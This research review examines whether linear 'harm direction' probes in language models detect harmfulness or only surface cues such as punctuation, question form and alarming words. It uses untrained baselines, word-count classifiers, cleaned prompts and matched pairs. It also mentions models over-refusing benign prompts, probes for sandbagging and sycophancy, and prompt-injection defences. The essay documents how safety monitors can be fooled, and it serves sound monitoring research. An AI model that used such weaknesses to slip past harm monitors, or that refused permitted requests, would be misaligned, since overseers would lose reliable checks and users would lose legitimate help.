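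Researchers have known since the early days of probing that random networks can be strong baselines. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the random layers of an untrained image network reduced a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that Conneau and colleagues classified the sentiment of film reviews with up to 80.7% accuracy using randomly initialised sentence encoders. In its own tests on another sentiment dataset, random networks averaged 57.8% and peaked at 76%. Because the baseline can be high or close to chance, researchers have to measure it for each dataset.

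In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a trained network could predict chemical properties of 32,054 molecules, but probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of them on every property. For drug-likeness, the main property, the scores were 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for the untrained copy. The paper therefore did not interpret the high scores as evidence that the network had acquired knowledge of chemistry.

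According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), the theory of random features implies that a wide enough random network makes almost any smooth function of its inputs linearly decodable. This goes further than Cover's result, which concerns only the training points. The paper recommends tests that do not depend on a probe's accuracy in one setting, such as checking whether the probe transfers to other conditions.

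If the trained and untrained networks score equally well, the trained one may still have learned something relevant, since both may be near the ceiling on an easy task. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Linear probes tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

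A simple remedy is to give the probe less training data. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which probes on trained and untrained networks had nearly equal accuracy until the probes' training sets were reduced, after which probes on the trained networks were clearly more accurate. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn the probe. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well requires more bits. The paper found large differences between trained and random networks on this measure, even where their accuracy differed little.

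A clear advantage for the trained network is also hard to interpret. In a random network, the vectors for "bomb" and "explosive" are no more alike than those for "bomb" and "teapot". A trained model places related words close together, so a probe that has learned to flag "bomb" may flag "explosive" too. The probe would then beat the untrained baseline on new prompts, but this would only show that the model represents word meanings, which is enough to detect prompts that *look* harmful. The trained model, unlike the random one, may also have learned to refuse, and the probe may be detecting that.

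### Olmo 3 7B from initialization to instruction tuning

In 2026 a research team applied the untrained baseline to harm directions and tracked them through training. The team examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a language model whose developers have released copies saved at many points during training. The earliest checkpoint was the network with its initial random weights, the next came after 1,000 training steps, and the last four were the finished base model and three stages of instruction tuning.

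The harmful prompts came from seven categories of BeaverTails: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, the team used 1,000 prompts for training and about 150 for testing, and matched them with equal numbers of harmless prompts from Alpaca. It also built a general harm category from a balanced mixture of the seven. At every checkpoint, the team computed a difference-of-means direction from the activations after layer 15, the layer with the highest AUROC in the final model.

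On held-out prompts from the same sources, AUROC was already around 0.9 or higher near initialization, and it stayed close to 1 for the rest of training. The curves for the seven categories were nearly identical. A network that had learned little or nothing therefore produced a result that would normally count as good evidence of a harm representation. The high accuracy that Wang and colleagues found after the first layer of trained models, including 94.2% for Gemma-3-4B, is consistent with this.

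To test how much the separation depended on vocabulary, the team had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, then scored the new versions with the original directions. At early checkpoints, AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even at initialization, so the rewording had left some cue in place. The rewording instructions may be partly responsible. The model was told to use obscure slang or clinical terms in the harmful prompts and formal or technical phrasing in the harmless ones, and only the harmful prompts had to match the original length and punctuation.

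The team also used prompts from other datasets. With harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark and several sets of harmless ones, some early checkpoints still had surprisingly high scores. But the randomly initialised network was near chance, with AUROCs of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, on Wang and colleagues' "cleaned" prompts, which replace the harmful content of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts but keep the sentence structure. Scores on these prompts tended to rise during training. When the harmless versions had also been paraphrased, early scores were high again.

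Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions still contain different content words, yet the untrained network barely separated them. Its earlier success probably came largely from general phrasing. BeaverTails consists mostly of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, and paraphrasing only the harmless prompts creates a new difference in phrasing. Alternatively, AdvBench and HarmBench may use harmful words that are rare in BeaverTails, leaving the untrained network no basis for recognising them. In either case, the rise in scores during training is much better evidence of learning than the high scores on BeaverTails and Alpaca, although learned word meanings could also explain the rise.

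A comparison with truthfulness suggests that the high starting point was due to the harm data rather than a general feature of the method. The team fitted a direction to true and false statements about cities, and its AUROC started well below the ceiling and rose during pretraining. The truth of these statements depends on how the words are combined. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" differ by one word, and "Japan" also appears in true statements, so word counts give a probe little help.

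The team ran a shuffled-label control too, and found a complication. It randomly reassigned the labels of the training prompts 20 times, computed a direction each time and tested it on the real labels. Average AUROC was 0.51, as we would expect. At later checkpoints, however, individual runs often landed far above or below 0.5. To see why, suppose we divide 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts at random into two equal groups, and by chance the first contains 510 of the harmful ones and the second 490. The difference between the group averages then contains

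(0.51 − 0.49) × (harmful mean − harmless mean)

plus noise. If the two real classes are far apart compared with the noise, even this 2% remainder can line the direction up with the true one. A surplus of harmless prompts in the first group would reverse it and push AUROC towards zero. A single shuffled run can therefore mislead, and an average near 0.5 can hide the spread, so researchers should report the individual runs.

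Finally, the team tested whether directions from six checkpoints could control behaviour. It added each direction to the activations of the final instruction-tuned model while the model responded to a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Without intervention, the model refused about 31% of the questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints often turned its replies into nonsense. Rescaling them did not give reliable control over refusal, even though they had separated harmful from harmless prompts at their own checkpoints.

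Directions from about step 100,000 on had modest but predictable effects at low strengths, and directions from the instruction-tuned checkpoints increased refusals sharply. Pushing towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything, while pushing away from it reduced refusals only slightly.

This is good evidence that a direction can separate prompts without being useful for changing a model's behaviour, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Training changes how a network arranges information, so a direction computed from the random network may correspond to something quite different in the trained one. Tests on other checkpoints showed signs of this. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but less well after instruction tuning, while those from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both stages. An early direction could therefore fail to steer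 the final model because it captured only surface features, or because it no longer corresponds to the same information. Steering the random network itself would not show which explanation is right, because that network cannot refuse anything.

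## Comparing the probe with the words and format of the prompt

A probe on an untrained network can succeed only by using properties of the text, and sometimes a single character is enough. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the AdvBench prompts ended with a full stop and hardly any of the Alpaca prompts did, which was enough for an AUROC above 0.99.

A classifier that relied on final punctuation could not separate HarmBench, a second harmful dataset, from Alpaca. None of Llorente-Saguer's HarmBench prompts ended in punctuation, so the classifier would give them the same score as nearly all the Alpaca prompts, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. His directions separated AdvBench from Alpaca without the punctuation, so they must have depended on something else, but that could still be wording.

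Closing punctuation can instead mark the harmless prompts, depending on which copy of the data a researcher uses. The public page for *alpaca cleaned*, an edited version of Alpaca, begins with two punctuated prompts, "Give three tips for staying healthy." and "What are the three primary colors?", and some copies of AdvBench have no full stops. A probe could use this difference just as well, so it helps to count the punctuation in the exact strings that go into the model.

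### Building a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is a more general check than deleting cues one by one, which only removes the cues we have thought of. We train a second classifier on the same prompts, using only their text, and see how much of the probe's accuracy it can match.

Wang and colleagues used a simple method called naive Bayes. It counts single words, pairs of neighbouring words or runs of three, ignoring any that occur in only one training prompt. With single words, the score of a prompt is

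score = log(number of harmful prompts / number of harmless prompts) + sum over its words of log(*P*(word | harmful) / *P*(word | harmless))

Here *P*(word | harmful) is the word's share of all the words in the harmful training prompts. A positive score means "harmful". We add one to every count so that a word missing from one class does not decide the result by itself.

For example, take equal numbers of harmful and harmless training prompts, with the same number of words in each class. The word "tutorial" occurs 59 times in the harmful prompts and 5 times in the harmless ones. Adding one to each count gives a ratio of 60/6 = 10. "Bread" occurs 0 times and 4 times, so its ratio is 1/5. If the other words are neutral, "Write a tutorial on baking bread" scores log 10 + log 1/5 = log 2. This is above zero, so the classifier wrongly flags the prompt as harmful, because "tutorial" occurs mostly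 in harmful prompts in its training data.

A word-count classifier scores a prompt with a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, but over word counts instead of activations. For a fair comparison, both classifiers need the same training prompts, test prompts and measure. The baseline also has to include the cues we are worried about. Many word-counting tools discard punctuation by default, so a baseline built with one would miss the full stop. Counting short runs of characters, including punctuation, solves this. A separate baseline that uses only length, opening word and closing punctuation can show how much of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts comes from format rather than vocabulary.

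If the baseline does as well as the probe, the experiment gives no evidence that the activations add anything to the text. The probe might still be using something deeper, but this dataset can't show it. If the probe does clearly better, it uses information the baseline lacks. That information might be about harmfulness, or only about the meanings of individual words, which word counts do not capture.

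### How well word counts do

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which used only word counts, on the same pairs of datasets as the probes that had scored above 98%. These classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate on held-out prompts, and most were above 95%. Word counts can therefore separate most of the harmful and harmless prompts in the standard experiment without a language model, so a probe's high score is poor evidence that the model represents harmfulness.

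Wang and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which overstates the word counts' performance a little, since a classifier with 95% accuracy makes five times as many mistakes as one with 99%. The lowest scores may also be worse than they look. The team used at most 500 prompts from each dataset, and the harmful set MaliciousInstruct has only 100. With 100 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, a classifier that labels every prompt harmless is 83% accurate, so if the 84% came from a pair like this, the word counts were barely better than that. Reporting AUROC would have avoided the ambiguity.

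### Collapse on new datasets

A probe that has learned a cue specific to its training data should fail on data without that cue. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions (a list of questions on prohibited topics). They tested the probes on AdvBench, HarmBench and Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions. They did this for seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

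The probes trained on BeaverTails detected only 12–43% of the AdvBench prompts and 11–31% of the HarmBench prompts. Those trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected at most 15% of AdvBench and 8% of HarmBench. For Gemma-3-27B, the ForbiddenQuestions probe detected 1.2% of AdvBench and none of HarmBench, though it had scored 99.4% on held-out prompts from its own sources. Accuracy on the harmless Dolly prompts was between 79% and 95%.

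The Gemma-3-27B probe flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 1.2% of the harmful AdvBench prompts. For five of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of AdvBench than of Dolly, and for nine it flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. Moving the threshold would not have made these probes good detectors. A uniform shift in the scores does not explain these results well, because it would lower accuracy but leave the ranking of the prompts intact.

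The form of the prompts could explain much of this. Both harmful training sets are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions, so a probe trained on them can do well by classifying questions as harmful. It would then miss harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mostly instructions, and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly.

Reading a different layer did not help much. In three models, probes trained on BeaverTails caught 32–46% of AdvBench from the middle layer, 34–43% from the last and 23–33% from the first. Results were similar for base and instruction-tuned models, so safety training probably did not cause the poor transfer. Probes transferred much better in other experiments, including Llorente-Saguer's, that used different training prompts.

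### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

To test the effect of form more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and prompts from Alpaca or Dolly, then tested the probes on the cleaned prompts.

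The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "harmless". For Gemma-3-4B, the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an accuracy of 24.4% on the cleaned prompts, so it still flagged about three quarters of them as harmful after the harmful content was gone. The paper describes this as a fall from 99.0%, which a reader could misread as meaning that the probe stopped reacting to the prompts. Across three models, four harmful datasets and both harmless ones, accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 8% and 37%.

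GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their sentence structure and typical phrases but keeping their harmless meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Harmful set | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts the probe called harmless | Paraphrased versions the probe called harmless |
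|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

This is strong evidence that the probes relied on how the prompts were phrased. Changing the type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also got only about 23–30% of the cleaned prompts right.

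However, the replaced words must also have made some difference. A probe that used only phrasing would have flagged nearly all the cleaned prompts, since GPT-4o had kept their structure, yet 21–37% of those in the table were classified as harmless. The difference might have been larger if GPT-4o had chosen the words freely, but it was instructed to use words that looked or sounded like the originals, with examples such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Words with similar spellings can share tokens, so part of the original cue may remain in the cleaned prompt.

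The experiment also lacks a useful comparison with harmful prompts that are paraphrased but not cleaned. A probe that depends only on phrasing would miss most of these. If the probe still classified them as harmful, its output would have to depend on content too.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes respond to trigger words by running them on the safe XSTest prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts as harmful. The team attributes this to the alarming vocabulary, which is plausible, but sentence form could also explain some of the false alarms. Measuring the false-alarm rate on questions with the same form but no alarming words would help separate the two effects.

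### Whether the model lacks the information

Wang and colleagues' results show what their probes learned, but not that the activations lack information about harm. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the harmful format. Because format and harmfulness always went together, a probe could rely on format without becoming less accurate on that data.

A small example shows how a probe can fail even when the activations contain a perfect record of harm. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. The first is 3 for prompts in AdvBench's format and 0 for prompts in Alpaca's. The second is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The AdvBench prompts are then all at (3, 2) and the Alpaca prompts at (0, 0). The difference-of-means direction is (3, 2), and with the threshold halfway between the classes,

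score = 3 × format + 2 × harm − 6.5

AdvBench prompts score 6.5 and Alpaca prompts −6.5, so the probe classifies held-out data perfectly. A cleaned AdvBench prompt, at (3, 0), scores 2.5, so the probe flags it. A harmful prompt in Alpaca's format, at (0, 2), scores −2.5, so the probe misses it. Wang and colleagues found these same two failures. The probe makes both errors because format separates the training classes by a larger distance than harmfulness does.

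Adding cleaned prompts to the harmless training set can fix this problem. Format then no longer predicts the label, and the probe can learn to use the second coordinate. Wang and colleagues' data could easily be used to try this, by training a probe on some of the original prompts and their cleaned versions and testing it on the rest. If the new probe still failed, we would have some reason to doubt that the information was there in linear form.

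In the example, the original probe also scores each harmful prompt higher than its cleaned version (6.5 versus 2.5). Accuracy at the old threshold does not reflect this difference, but the AUROC for separating the originals from their cleaned versions would be 1. Real activations may behave somewhat similarly, since AUROC on the same cleaned prompts tended to rise as Olmo 3 was trained.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They inferred that the activations mainly reflect structure, because harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell into similar clusters. That may be true of the largest differences, but such a plot can miss a smaller difference that a probe would easily detect. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction was on average about 82° from the leading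 component for harmless prompts, so a plot along that component would show almost none of it.

### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each original prompt was harmful, unethical or illegal, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. The models were right on 99.8–100% of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts and 96.5–99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not use this understanding.

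The models' answers could also rest on surface cues. Word counts largely separate these same kinds of prompt, so a model's high accuracy on them is no better evidence of understanding than a probe's. The models do have the advantage that, unlike the probes, they had no labelled examples from this experiment, so they could not have learned from it that AdvBench's phrasing goes with harm. But they could have learned earlier that certain words usually go with harm, and AdvBench has been public since 2023, so some of its prompts may have been in their training data.

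Li et al. (2026) studied models with defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model processes. Inserting a single token that was common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, even when the context was harmless. Detecting an injected instruction is a different task from judging a harmful request, but the result shows that a model's own decisions can depend on trigger words.

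A better test would ask the models the same question about the cleaned prompts. If they answered "No" for most of the prompts that the probes flagged, they would be distinguishing cases that the probes do not. This still would not prove that the activations the probes used contained the information, because the model may assess harm only when asked. To check this, we could compare a probe trained on activations from the bare prompts with one trained on activations from the same prompts inside the question.

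### Removing the telltale words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports an even larger failure. It tested linear probes that detected malicious intent almost perfectly, then removed the words that best predicted the label. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The paper describes such probes as "sophisticated keyword counters".

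The fall shows that the original scores depended heavily on those words. After the removal, the probe's scores were still strongly related to the labels, but in the wrong direction. An AUROC of 0.10 means that the harmless prompt gets the higher score in 90% of pairs, so reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC of 0.90. A probe with no information about the labels would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

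This can happen when the removed words outweighed an opposite effect from the rest of the prompt. Suppose a typical harmful prompt gets +4 from one word and −1 from everything else, while a typical harmless prompt scores 0. The harmful prompt scores 3 in total and ranks above the harmless one. Without the word, it scores −1 and ranks below it. The remaining text still differs between the classes, but we can't tell from the reversal whether that difference is related to harm.

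A more basic problem with removing words is that it can also remove the harm. If we delete "bomb" from "How to make a bomb", the request is no longer harmful, so even a perfect probe for harmfulness should give it a lower score. We would therefore expect AUROC to fall under either explanation, though only to about 0.5 if nothing else distinguished the classes. The result is easier to interpret if the edit preserves the harm, for example by replacing a blunt word with a harmless-sounding description of the same thing.

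Probes for other behaviours also depend on text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

*The Illusion of Intent* also compares harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, and standard probes had further weaknesses there. As a remedy, it proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs. A simple way to train on pairs is to ask only that the harmful prompt score higher than its partner, by making

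*w*·*x*(harmful) − *w*·*x*(harmless) = *w*·(*x*(harmful) − *x*(harmless))

as large as possible relative to the size of *w*. Anything that contributes equally to both activations cancels in the subtraction. In the two-coordinate example, (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2), so format disappears and only harm is left. In a preliminary pilot, the paper's method did substantially better than standard probes on pairs with the same vocabulary. This is promising, but a pilot cannot tell us how well such probes would do on pairs that someone else had written in a different way.

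### Building matched pairs

A matched pair is a harmful and a harmless prompt that are otherwise as similar as possible. Even when the wording within each pair is similar, the same cue can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts across the whole set. For example, if every harmful prompt contains "bomb" and every harmless partner contains "bread", a word-count classifier will separate them perfectly.

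Negation creates the same difficulty, because a probe could separate a statement from its negation just by detecting the word "not". In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of harmful and safe statements. In one dataset, they made derogatory claims about groups safe by adding "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the consistency scores of models whose activations had been consistent across the opposite statements, as we would expect if the meaning of "not" mattered and not just the presence of another token. Their other dataset avoided the problem by pairing harmful statements with separately written safe ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", but these pairs differ in more of their words.

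We can remove single-word cues by making the label depend on a combination of words. In the following set, every word occurs equally often in harmful and harmless prompts.

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| How do I make it harder for a guest to leave the house? | harmful |
| How do I make it easier for a guest to leave the house? | harmless |
| How do I make it harder for a burglar to enter the house? | harmless |
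| How do I make it easier for a burglar to enter the house? | harmful |

A classifier that adds up a fixed amount for each word cannot get all four right. The two harmful prompts together contain the same words as the two harmless ones, so the two pairs have the same total score. The harmful prompts therefore can't both score above the threshold while the harmless ones both score below it. Cover's result rules out the same arrangement, a square whose diagonally opposite corners share a label. Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't help either, because "harder" and "guest" are too far apart. A probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the words into something that differs between the two classes.

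Writing a few hundred such prompts takes more care than cleaning an existing benchmark:

- Start half the pairs from a harmful prompt and half from a harmless one. If a language model edits only the harmful prompts, its style will mark the harmless versions.
- Have people who do not know the intended labels judge which prompt is more harmful and whether both sound natural. Drop the pairs they disagree about.
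- Keep all prompts built from one template together, either in training or in testing. Otherwise a probe can succeed by memorising which version of "harder for a guest" was harmful.
- Run the text-only baseline on the finished set before looking at any activations. It should get close to 50% of the pairs in the right order. If it does much better, the pairs still contain a cue.

The main measure is the share of test pairs in which the harmful prompt gets the higher score (chance is about 50%). Accuracy at a fixed threshold is worth reporting separately, because a probe can rank every pair correctly and still label both prompts in a pair as harmful.

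It helps to test two probes, one trained on a standard combination such as AdvBench and Alpaca and one on other matched pairs, because the results are then fairly easy to interpret.

| Text-only baseline | Probe trained on standard data | Probe trained on other pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 50% | high | high | The activations contain information beyond the controlled cues, and the standard probe already uses it. |
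| near 50% | near 50% | high | The information is there, but the standard probe relies on something else. |
| near 50% | near 50% | near 50% | There is no evidence of the information at this layer and token. More pairs or another layer might change that. |
| high | any | any | The pairs still contain a surface cue and need rewriting. |

Wang and colleagues did not train a probe on pairs, so their results fit either the second or third row. The pilot in *The Illusion of Intent* favours the second.

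## Testing the probe on new prompts that only sound harmful

Good matched pairs take a lot of work to write. A quicker test is to run the probe on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Ordinary harmless prompts cannot show whether the probe detects harmfulness or alarming wording, because they have neither.

The choice of harmless prompts can greatly change a detector's results. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, the safety classifier ShieldGemma caught 80–95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but only 15–31% when they were the safe prompts from XSTest.

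The test also needs harmful prompts with the same alarming words. A probe that detects only how dangerous a prompt sounds cannot reliably rank "How can I kill a person?" above "How can I kill a Python process?" Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40–80% of the safe XSTest prompts as harmful, but did not report how the unsafe ones scored. If the unsafe prompts scored higher, the probes had picked up some information about harm despite the false alarms.

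### Holding out whole types of prompt

Tsatsos used both halves of XSTest to train probes on four base models. The safe prompts come in ten types, including homonyms (such as "kill" in the Python question), figures of speech, definitions and questions about historical events. Tsatsos grouped each safe type with its unsafe contrasts, which use the same alarming words. Some types share contrasts, so there were eight groups. Each probe was trained on seven groups and scored on the eighth, with each group held out in turn. This way, a probe can't succeed by learning from other homonym prompts that "Python" marks a safe one.

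A probe that relied only on the alarming words would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. The four probes averaged between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted strings of three to five characters, reached 0.728. Counting single words gave 0.679, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. For every model, the probe beat the best text-only classifier on all eight groups, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average.

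This is good evidence that the activations contain useful information that word and character counts miss. Each test group has only 50 to 75 prompts, and any two training sets share six of their seven groups, so Tsatsos relies on the agreement between models rather than on the confidence intervals. The text-only score of 0.728 shows that XSTest still contains some surface cues.

The probe's advantage over the character-counting classifier might come largely from word meanings. The language model has already learned that people, unlike computer processes, can be hurt, whereas the classifier has to learn this from a few hundred labelled prompts. A probe could do well by detecting an alarming word together with a word for a possible victim. Training the same probe on the average of the prompt's initial token vectors, before any layer has combined them, would show how much of the advantage individual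 word meanings can explain.

### The same probes on OR-Bench

Tsatsos then trained each probe once on all of XSTest and tested it on OR-Bench, whose prompts other people had produced by a different method. The test compared OR-Bench's toxic prompts with harmless ones from its Hard-1K subset. According to *OR-Bench Hard-1K*, Inspect Evals' catalogue entry for the benchmark, a language model rewrote toxic requests into harmless borderline ones, model moderators filtered the results, and the subset kept prompts that at least three leading models had rejected.

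| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Hard-1K prompts flagged | Alpaca prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – | – |

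The probes' performance fell much more than the text-only classifier's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's remaining advantage over the classifier was only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped, but on Qwen2.5-32B the advantage was still 0.20.

The last three columns give the share of prompts that scored above zero, the probe's default threshold. The probes flagged very few ordinary instructions, about a third of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and most of the toxic ones. They therefore seem to respond partly to the appearance of harm (or to sensitive topics) and partly to whatever distinguishes toxic prompts from Hard-1K prompts. Every probe separated the same toxic prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. A researcher who used only Alpaca as the harmless set would have concluded that the probes transferred almost perfectly.

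Tsatsos also translated the direction in Qwen2.5-14B into words. The words at the unsafe end included "anonymous", "sex", "rape" and "contraception", but no refusal words such as "sorry". "Contraception" suggests a sensitive topic more than a harmful request. But the same method gave only word fragments for two of the models, and Tsatsos does not rely on it.

The false-alarm rates probably overstate how often these probes would flag alarming but harmless prompts in ordinary use, because Hard-1K was selected from prompts that models wrongly refuse. Some of the false alarms might also be labeling errors. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 as moderators, and warn that this could bias results for related models. If a rewritten request kept some of the original's harm and the moderators missed it, a probe that correctly flagged the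 request would be scored as wrong. People could measure how often this happens by relabeling a sample of the flagged prompts without seeing the original labels.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

Tsatsos also tried the threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. It caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because they scored lower. A threshold set on one dataset could therefore miss most of the harmful prompts in another.

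Overfitting may explain part of this failure. The new threshold must have been above zero, because at zero the same probes caught 59–81% of the toxic prompts. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out XSTest prompts would normally need a threshold below zero to catch 90% of the unsafe ones, so Tsatsos probably set the threshold on the probe's own training prompts. A probe can give its training prompts more extreme scores than new ones, so a threshold set on them would be too strict for any new data. Setting the threshold on held-out XSTest prompts would show how much of the failure is due to the change of dataset.

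Thresholds also did not transfer well between models. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining, to two models built from the same base: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a version DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by R1. The difference-of-means direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation of 30° should leave about 87% of the distance between the classes along the old direction (cos 30° ≈ 0.87), which is usually enough to preserve most of the ranking. But on the models trained on R1's reasoning, the probes flagged 38–68% of the Hard-1K prompts, versus 29–42% on the base models.

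### Why two studies disagree about HarmBench

Published results on unseen harmful prompts seem to contradict each other, though the two experiments differ in several ways. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions and chose the layer without using HarmBench, and the directions separated HarmBench prompts from Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.961. Wang and colleagues' probes classified between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful.

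| | Llorente-Saguer | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | AdvBench, mostly instructions | BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, mostly questions |
| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| Closing punctuation | removed | no removal described |
| Activation | largest value of each coordinate across the prompt | last token, last layer |
| Measure on HarmBench | AUROC | share flagged at the trained threshold |

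The difference in measures explains some of the gap, since a probe can rank prompts well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. But it can't explain all of it. If a probe flags a share *f* of the harmless prompts and a share *t* of the harmful ones, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − *f* × (1 − *t*)

because every harmless prompt above the threshold outranks every harmful prompt below it. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of HarmBench, so its AUROC on these two sets was at most 0.898. The same calculation for all 14 of Wang and colleagues' probes gives upper limits between 0.83 and 0.95. None of them could have ranked HarmBench above Dolly as well as Llorente-Saguer's directions ranked it above Alpaca, though they might have done better against Alpaca, which they had trained on.

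The form of the training prompts is probably the main reason the two studies' results differ. Wang and colleagues' probes could have learned to treat questions as harmful. AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca are all mostly instructions, so this cue would have helped much less in finding Llorente-Saguer's directions and would have reduced their accuracy on HarmBench much less. The evidence from Wang and colleagues' paraphrased prompts fits this explanation, but it is an inference because the studies also differ in other ways. A direct check would be to train Wang and colleagues' classifier on AdvBench and Alpaca, change nothing else, and test it on HarmBench.

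Removing the punctuation may also have helped Llorente-Saguer's directions transfer, because HarmBench lacks AdvBench's full stops. Wang and colleagues' probes might similarly have learned to rely on question marks. Neither study compared transfer with and without punctuation, so this explanation is also an inference.

Pooling is a less likely explanation, because Llorente-Saguer also got good transfer using the last token. On four instruction-tuned models, average AUROC over all his test prompts was 0.972 without a chat template and 0.993 with one. HarmBench made up 200 of the 670 harmful test prompts. Even if every ranking error involved a HarmBench prompt, average AUROC on HarmBench would be at least about 0.91 without the template and 0.98 with it.

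Llorente-Saguer's results on XSTest are hard to interpret. His directions separated HarmBench from the safe XSTest prompts with an average AUROC of 0.979, which is higher than against Alpaca. Directions that responded to alarming words should do worse against XSTest, but XSTest consists mostly of questions, and a direction that gave questions low scores would do better. In three of the 12 models, a direction computed from Alpaca prompts alone, without any harmful examples, separated HarmBench from safe XSTest with an AUROC above 0.90. It could only have used some difference that is also prominent among everyday instructions. Question form is a plausible candidate, though nobody has tested it. Comparing the safe XSTest prompts with XSTest's unsafe contrasts, as Tsatsos did, largely avoids the problem.

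### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported finding the question cue in similar data. They had trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model, to separate HarmBench from Alpaca. They were comparing these probes with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. One of the features that best separated the two datasets seemed to detect question marks, and the team found that only Alpaca contained questions. In Wang and colleagues' training data, the harmful prompts were mostly questions, so a probe relying on this cue could classify questions as harmful after training on their data and as harmless after training on HarmBench and Alpaca. The Google DeepMind team removed this and other formatting differences before running the main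 experiment.

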